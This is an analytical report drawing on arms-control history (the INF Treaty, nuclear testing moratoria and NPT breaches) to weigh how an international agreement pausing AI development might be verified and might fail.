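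In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, which had not met since 2000. The commission met in November and made no progress, and the following month Russia reportedly deployed the missile. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records that a White House official, Christopher Ford, publicly named the 9M729 in November 2017. Russia then acknowledged for the first time that the missile existed, but said it could not fly far enough to violate the treaty. A second commission meeting that December also failed.

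The Trump administration at first tried to save the treaty. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against the organizations that built the missile and began research on an American equivalent, and said it would stop both if Russia complied. But on 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave. In December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply, and NATO's foreign ministers formally accepted the American finding of a Russian violation, which the alliance's secretary general had called only the "most plausible assessment" two months earlier.

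At a final meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its limited range if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

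### The missiles that followed

The Pentagon had already scheduled a cruise missile test for that month, and on 18 August it launched a Tomahawk from the ground using a version of the Mk-41 launcher. In December it tested a ballistic missile. The August test didn't prove that the launchers in Romania could also launch Tomahawks, but it made Russia's complaint harder to dismiss.

In 2019 Putin declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that the United States told its allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of the missile, and that Russia may since have added a fifth. In 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections, with Americans checking Kaliningrad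 for the missile and Russians checking the launchers in Romania and Poland. By January 2022 the United States was willing to discuss limits on such missiles, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

American missiles reached Asia before Europe. The US Army sent its Typhon system, which launches Tomahawks from the ground, to exercises in the Philippines in 2024 and in Australia in July 2025. That month it also sent a hypersonic missile to Australia, the weapon's first deployment abroad. On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry said, in a statement carried by TASS, that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. The next month the Army took Typhon to Japan for training.

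American deployments in Europe have moved more slowly. The Biden administration said in July 2024 that it would temporarily station a Typhon unit in Germany, but the Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026, according to Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) describes a media report that the Pentagon was worried about provoking Russia. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reports that Germany decided in July to buy its own Tomahawks and launchers. The first may not arrive until 2031, according to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

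Russia has meanwhile fielded a second weapon in the banned range, the Oreshnik ballistic missile. In November 2024 it fired one at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, with inert projectiles instead of warheads. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) uses satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely base. The missile can probably carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 kilometres. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the brigade equipped with it were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). In October the Russian state agency RIA Novosti described the missile as stationed there.

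### Why catching Russia did not save the treaty

American intelligence eventually found the missile, but the treaty provided no way to settle the dispute that followed. Either party could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, and the other had to attend, but the commission could not rule on who was right, order an inspection or impose a penalty. Coats said Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Revealing more to convince doubters increased the risk of helping Russia hide the next missile.

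By 2019 it was also unclear what would count as proof of compliance. American officials said that inspecting the missile could not establish its range, so Russia would have to destroy it. Russia insisted that the missile was legal, but even if that was true, it would have had no less drastic way to prove it.

The United States could stay in the treaty while Russia broke it, deploy more of the sea- and air-launched missiles that were still legal, or leave. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", an argument for patience. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had warned Congress in 2014 that Russia might welcome an American exit. Russia could have withdrawn lawfully and taken the blame, but Coats thought it had preferred to keep the United States constrained while it built the missile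 in secret. Models of cooperation often rely on the threat of ending an agreement to deter cheating, but that threat is weak against a party content to see the agreement end.

An older dispute, over the ABM Treaty, ended better. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar whose location and direction broke the treaty. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. Neither the ABM Treaty nor the INF Treaty had an enforceable remedy, so the outcome depended on what the violator wanted. In this case, the Soviet government came to value the agreement and better relations more than the radar.

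An AI agreement could run into both problems. A developer might split a forbidden training project into parts that each looked allowed, and inspectors might need years to connect them. The parties would also need to agree in advance on what evidence would be enough and what a violator would have to dismantle. Eleven years passed between the first 9M729 test and the end of the treaty, which would be far too slow for AI.

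### The country outside the treaty

A two-party ban becomes less valuable to its members as an outsider builds the weapons they have given up. China built such missiles in large numbers. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty had China been a member.

Russia complained about countries outside the treaty before the United States did. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, and the United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but no other country joined. China would have had to scrap most of its missile force in return for restraint that Russia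 and the United States were already exercising. An outsider is much harder to bring into a ban once it has built the weapon.

So China may have contributed to Russia's breach as well as to America's exit, though other motives were at least as plausible. Coats judged that Russia had designed its new precision missiles to threaten European military and economic targets, and Russian officials had long complained about NATO's expansion and missile defences.

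Several facts support the view that China was the main reason the United States left the treaty. In 2014, John Bolton argued that the United States should use Russia's breach as an opportunity to withdraw, because countries such as China faced no limits. He was Trump's national security adviser when Trump announced the exit and cited China alongside Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months. The later deployments to the Philippines, Australia and Japan fit this account, though the first came more than four years after the exit and other officials ordered them.

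The argument that Russia's breach motivated the American withdrawal rests on what the U.S. government did before October 2018. China's force was already large in 2017, yet the Trump administration promised to drop its own missile research if Russia complied. Critics of withdrawal pointed out that American ships and aircraft could already cover targets in China without breaking the treaty. Supporters replied that land-based missiles would help because air bases in the region were vulnerable and the Navy was stretched. After the exit, the State Department repeated its finding against Russia in that year's compliance report, as Bugos (2019) describes in *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. The repeated finding is weak evidence of motive, since a government leaving a treaty has every reason to stress the other side's violation.

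The breach probably made withdrawal easier to defend, especially to NATO allies who valued the treaty, while concern about China made some officials more eager to leave. If Russia had complied, the United States might have stayed for years, or it might have left later and cited only China. This case alone can't settle the question, because both pressures grew over the same decade and the officials weighing them changed too. The radar dispute shows that a treaty can survive a breach when no outside power is gaining from the ban, but Gorbachev, who wanted agreements, was in power at the time. New START doesn't help much in separating the two pressures, because arguments about Russian compliance and about China overlapped there too.

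The treaty's lifespan is open to dispute. It was legally in force for 31 years. But if a restraint regime fails when a party stops holding back, this one lasted about 20 years, until Russia first tested the missile in 2008, or about 28, until Russia deployed it in 2016.

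## Case history: restraint in nuclear testing since 1958

The missile treaties were all formal agreements, but governments have also held back for long periods without one. The main example is nuclear testing, in which a state explodes a device to learn whether the design works and what effects it has. Since 1958 the nuclear powers have limited testing through parallel promises, which collapsed in under three years, then through a treaty banning some tests, and then through a treaty that bans all tests but has never taken effect. Although no treaty in force requires the present halt, the five countries that have tested most have acknowledged no test since 1996.

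### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing unpopular in the 1950s. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, far more than its designers expected, and the fallout forced people to leave nearby Pacific atolls. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a control system could detect violations of a test ban. On 22 August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

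The nuclear powers tested heavily until the talks opened on 31 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests in 1958, compared with 55 the year before. The United States and Britain stopped on the opening day, but the Soviet Union continued into November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said the United States was no longer bound by its offer to stop testing but would keep to it for the time being. The Soviet Union soon stopped too, and no country tested in 1959.

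The three governments had signed nothing and allowed no inspections. Their negotiators in Geneva hoped to agree on a treaty and a control system but got stuck on underground tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues that the experts had judged their system for detecting such tests largely on data from one explosion. American tests in October 1958 then suggested that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, but Soviet scientists rejected the new data.

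In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt to the end of the year. The Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, and Time observed that the United States would therefore suffer a propaganda loss if it went first. On 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said the United States would be "free to resume" from the new year but would announce any tests in advance. The halt lasted another twenty months without a firm American commitment.

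France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear device on 13 February 1960. It tested three times that year and twice in 1961. The Soviet Union complained that a NATO member was testing while its allies negotiated, but it waited more than eighteen months after the first French test to resume its own. France's tests gave the Soviet Union an argument for resuming, but they don't explain the timing.

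### How preparation shaped the Soviet resumption

On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev angrily overruled him. Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, attributes the decision mainly to the Berlin crisis, but also to Khrushchev's wish to look tough to the new American president, John F. Kennedy. The Soviet Union also had very few missiles that could reach the United States. On 30 August it announced it was abandoning the moratorium, claiming that the Americans were about to start testing underground. It resumed testing two days later.

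More than 40 tests followed in about two months, and the Soviet total for 1961 reached 59. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest ever. Its designers had built it in roughly four months, using a casing left over from a project cancelled before the moratorium and an efficient warhead design that the Soviet Union had tested in February 1958. Sakharov recalled thinking about such a bomb well before anyone formally asked for it.

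Kennedy said in an address published in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that he believed the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months. The size of the series supports him, since few laboratories could prepare 40 experiments from nothing in seven weeks. But the Soviet Union may not have had a long-standing plan to break the moratorium. Weapons laboratories were free to keep designing while it lasted, so untested designs would have accumulated even if Khrushchev decided to resume testing only in July.

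The United States had continued laboratory work too, but it had cut back its preparations for large tests. Defense Secretary McElroy explained the decision in 1959 in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. To hold a major overseas test series in 1960, his department would have had to commit $30 to $40 million by the end of October 1959. He thought this unwise while the outcome of the talks was unknown, so he limited spending and accepted that the series could not take place before the spring of 1961.

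When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States tested underground within two weeks but took almost eight months to test in the atmosphere. Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He promised never again to offer an "uninspected moratorium". Ten months later, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he repeated that refusal but said the country was ready to resume testing at any time. Staying ready was easier by then because the laboratories had just finished a busy year of tests.

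The powers conducted 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. Even with the two quiet years, testing averaged 63 a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with 55 in 1957. On these figures, the moratorium delayed tests but did little to reduce their number. It may not have caused the surge, since the Berlin crisis and the race to arm new missiles might have increased testing anyway. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, estimate that 77 percent of the explosive energy of all Soviet tests came from those in 1961 and 1962.

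### What the 1963 ban gave up

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. They could detect most tests of the banned kinds from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

| Country | Tests up to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 onwards |
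|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 9 | 201 |
| China | 0 | 45 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 600 | 1,456 |

Testing became more frequent after the ban. The world averaged about 32 tests a year up to 1963 and about 44 a year from 1964 to 1996, based on totals added up from the Arms Control Association's yearly figures. France and China, which did not join the treaty, account for part of the increase, but the United States and the Soviet Union also carried out most of their tests after signing.

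The tests did become much smaller. Norris and Cochran's figures imply that the average Soviet test released about 1.1 megatons up to 1963 and about 0.08 megatons afterwards. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 0.15 megatons, which explains some of that drop. The signatories gave up very large explosions, and with them most of the fallout, but could keep developing new warheads.

The countries that agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere also gave up some knowledge. In March 1962 Kennedy had argued that only atmospheric tests could show how nuclear explosions would affect radar, communications and missile defences. He said progress in many areas was "stifled" without them. In August 1963 his government signed a treaty prohibiting such tests. By then the United States had completed its 1962 test series and collected much of the data it wanted, so it gave up less by signing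 than it would have a year earlier.

None of the three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is known to have tested in the atmosphere since it took effect. France and China exploded about 70 more devices in the atmosphere before France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. The ban has lasted 63 years among its first members, but it's weak evidence that states will keep an agreement that stops them from developing a weapon they want.

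### A complete ban that is not in force

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and declared a moratorium the next year, and the United States followed in 1992. Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. The conference there needed consensus to adopt a text and failed to reach it. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. President Bill Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

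The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states, which all had nuclear power or research reactors when the negotiators drew up the list, have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing: those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The rule was meant to prevent a ban that left out a country capable of building a bomb, but it lets any one of the 44 block the treaty by not ratifying it.

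The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against; approval needed 67. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests, or detect small tests by others. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position and would not test first. Smaller countries are still joining. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports a case from 2026, but Tonga is not among the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect.

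The treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. Hundreds of stations record shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean tests. But the CTBTO, which runs the stations, cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the organization is also short of money, which threatens the monitoring.

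### Who has tested since, and why others have not

| Country | Last acknowledged test | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | October 1990 | Ratified, then revoked |
| Britain | November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | Signed only |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed only |
| India | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Not signed |
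| North Korea | September 2017 | Not signed |

The present halt took several years to form. France ended its pause in 1995 and carried out six more tests before joining the treaty. China went on testing until two months before it signed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that only North Korea has tested this century. Countries other than the United States and Russia have carried out 23 tests since the start of 1993, and none led either of those two to resume. In 1961, by contrast, the United States resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union doing so.

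The United States has less need to test than it did then. Its laboratories use the large body of data from its 1,030 tests to check computer simulations of how warheads age and perform. They also run subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The CTBT allows these experiments (TWZ, *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*). The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up.

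This explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint. China has only 45 tests to draw on and is expanding its arsenal, so it would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would. Its leaders may fear prompting American and Russian tests, or may value the diplomatic credit for holding back, but outsiders have little direct evidence of their reasoning. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) says that China is developing new, smaller warheads. If those designs need testing, the benefit to China of resuming tests is growing.

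### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the military, tests warheads, and does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Trump might have meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not make clear which. He also accused Russia and China of testing secretly. Both denied it, and Russia threatened to resume testing too, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

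The accusation against China became more specific on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno explained in Geneva why the United States had let New START expire. In the same speech, he said China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said China had hidden its activity by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Norris and Cochran say this can make a 10-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one. The United States and the Soviet Union both experimented with the technique during the Cold War.

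Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied in a statement carried by KION that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that both were more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site. A second American official, Christopher Yeaw, then cited readings from a station in Kazakhstan, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. China denied the charge, and its ambassador relied on Floyd's first statement, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). PISM, a Polish research institute, noted that no other government had confirmed the American claim, though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

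The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, so it could easily miss a smaller one in a cavity. But two faint tremors are weak evidence of a test, since small earthquakes and mining can cause similar signals. Inspectors could look for a cavity and radioactive traces if the treaty were in force, but the United States and China are among the countries keeping it from entering into force.

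Even a proven violation might be small. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but very small ones are hard to detect, and governments have not always counted them as tests. Norris and Cochran note that Russia's official list of Soviet tests leaves out most experiments that released the energy of about a ton of TNT or less. A country could break the ban with such experiments and still give up most of what it would learn from full-scale tests.

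So far the dispute has led to talks and better detection. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American and Chinese officials had been meeting quietly (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). They were discussing verification and ways to reduce risks, not a new treaty, according to a Russian radio station's summary (Говорит Москва, *WSJ*). By October they were considering visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

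On 30 September 2026, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, and announced the experiment the same day (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the method China is accused of using. No government has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017.

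### Why one informal halt lasted longer

The Soviet Union ended the first moratorium with two days' notice, and the United States, which had put off expensive preparations while talks continued, needed months to respond fully. That episode shows the risk of relying on promises, but the later halt shows that a promise can last much longer. It has continued despite the Senate's rejection of the CTBT, Russia's revocation of its ratification, tests by three newer nuclear powers and the expiry of New START.

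Neither halt had a ratified test ban in force behind it, so legal form cannot explain the difference. In 1958 warhead design was advancing quickly, mainly through tests. By the 1990s the leading powers had mature designs, decades of data and better computers. But the Cold War had also ended, and an international monitoring network soon followed. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

An AI halt agreed now would begin in conditions closer to those of 1958, because developers are still making rapid gains and expect more from each new generation of systems. The halt would be easier to keep if developers could get most of what they wanted from existing models, much as weapons laboratories now rely on old test data. But if they also used those models to improve their training methods, they could move faster once the halt ended.

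## Case history: breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The test bans mainly constrained states that already had nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to stop other states from getting them. At least four members have run large secret programmes in breach of it, and one of them, North Korea, left and built a bomb. Yet the treaty still has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

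### The bargain and the inspections

The treaty divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their nuclear weapons but must not help others acquire them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline for this. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so it cannot expire as New START did.

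Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's records, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

Inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to make. A weapon needs either plutonium, which engineers extract from used reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs use about 90 percent. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and the treaty lets members run them.

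For this system's first two decades, inspectors could see only what a state had declared, so a government that built a separate plant and fed it undeclared uranium could pass every inspection. The agency partly fixed this in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which states report much more and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-risk grantmaker writing in the magazine Asterisk, counts 140 states that have accepted it. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that even with the protocol, the agency has little authority to investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as computer studies.

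The IAEA cannot punish a violator itself. Its board of 35 states can find a member in noncompliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The five states with a veto on the Council are also the five that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

| Country | Hidden work began | Came to light | Who found it | Result |
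|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | UN inspectors after the Gulf War, helped by a defector | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | About 1989 | 1992 | IAEA inspectors, helped by American satellites | Left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Early 1980s | 2003 | American and British intelligence | Gave up the programme |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | 2002 | An exile group; the United States already knew part of it | Unresolved |

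### Iraq

In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq responded by starting a secret programme to enrich uranium. It relied mainly on calutrons, large electromagnets that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Suppliers and intelligence agencies were not watching for the parts because nobody expected a modern programme to use calutrons. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year and checked the declared fuel there, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work in other buildings on the same site.

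Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. The Security Council made unrestricted inspections a condition of the ceasefire, a defector described the calutrons, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away. Iraq had hidden the work for about nine years. After invading Kuwait, it had also planned to take bomb material from IAEA-inspected research reactor fuel between the inspectors' visits.

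Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme during the 1990s, but other governments no longer trusted Iraq's denials. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States, the treaty's most powerful member, did not accept this finding and invaded that month, partly on the claim that the programme had resumed. It found no active programme, which confirmed the IAEA's finding.

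### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency caught the false declaration within months. In early 1993 it asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

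North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment, and oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

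Critics of the 1994 agreement point out that North Korea took the oil while looking for another way to build a bomb. Its defenders point out that North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it was building, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the freeze also left about 8,000 used fuel rods in the country, sealed and under inspection, and North Korea could start extracting plutonium from them within months of the inspectors leaving.

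### Libya

Libya had done small undeclared uranium experiments since the early 1980s, but it lacked the engineers to build an enrichment plant. From the late 1990s it tried to buy one from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's bomb programme. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings of a weapon. The IAEA detected none of this. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they arranged the seizure of centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. In December Libya announced that it was giving up the programme, and the United States flew the most sensitive equipment out within weeks.

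Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States before the seizure, so discovery can't fully explain why it gave up its weapons programme. Muammar Gaddafi, its leader, wanted an end to sanctions, and he had just watched the invasion of Iraq. The programme was also far from producing a bomb, so Libya lost little by ending it. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited that outcome as a reason to keep their own weapons.

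### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites, one of them an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had started centrifuge work in the mid-1980s, and in 1991 it had imported uranium without telling the IAEA, its first known breach. In 2003 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. American intelligence agencies believe it also halted an organized effort to design a weapon that year. The suspension broke down in August 2005 under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. The IAEA board found Iran in noncompliance the next month. From 2006 the Security Council passed six resolutions on the programme, but Iran ignored most of their demands.

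Some later disputes were about when Iran had to declare a site. In 2003 Iran agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. In 2007 it returned, without the IAEA's consent, to an older rule that required only 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived. Iran used the older rule to justify not disclosing a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, until September 2009. The IAEA called the delay inconsistent with Iran's obligations, but its board never declared it a formal breach.

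In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted closer monitoring, disabled the core of a reactor suited to making plutonium, and limited its stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. In return the other parties lifted sanctions. The negotiators measured the deal by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. The limits would have started to expire in January 2026.

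President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. His administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran enough and did not cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. The IAEA and the other parties said Iran was complying, and it kept to the limits for another fourteen months. The deal's text said that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The European parties rejected that reading, though the US government later accepted it. Unlike the INF Treaty, which ended after one party cheated, this deal began to fail because a new American government no longer wanted it.

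### Enrichment, air strikes and the loss of inspections

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. By March 2022, American officials put its breakout time at as little as one week. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer, perhaps a year by one official estimate and several months by another. Officials said a return to the deal would not have restored the full one-year breakout time, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. A country that dismantles its machines under an agreement still knows how to build them, just as developers would still know the training methods they had developed before an AI pause.

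On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in noncompliance, after years of unanswered questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack, and by the end of the twelve-day war the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause in the 2015 deal that brought back the earlier UN sanctions.

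The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump listed preventing an Iranian bomb among his aims, although he had said in 2025 that the first strikes had "obliterated" the main enrichment sites. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) describes the effect of the 2026 strikes on nuclear facilities as unclear. In June the two sides agreed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The head of the IAEA expected inspections to follow, but Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). Fighting resumed in July.

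Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. They are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but since June 2025 they have been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, potentially enough for ten bombs. They also don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials both said this year that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

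The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants more than sanctions had, but they also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the country's nuclear material. Whether they were worthwhile depends on what Iran does next. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing by hiding its work better, and Iran now has far more expertise than Iraq had then.

Iran also threatens to leave the treaty. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that a member of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September. On 23 November, the head of a parliamentary committee told RIA Novosti that several bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision. Another legislator, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said senior officials had directed that Iran stay, according to the Egyptian news site Veto. He argued that Iran should withdraw only once it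 had a weapon. This is why continued membership is weak evidence of restraint. A member must give notice to withdraw, so a state that leaves before it has a bomb warns its enemies while it is still vulnerable.

### The 2026 review conference

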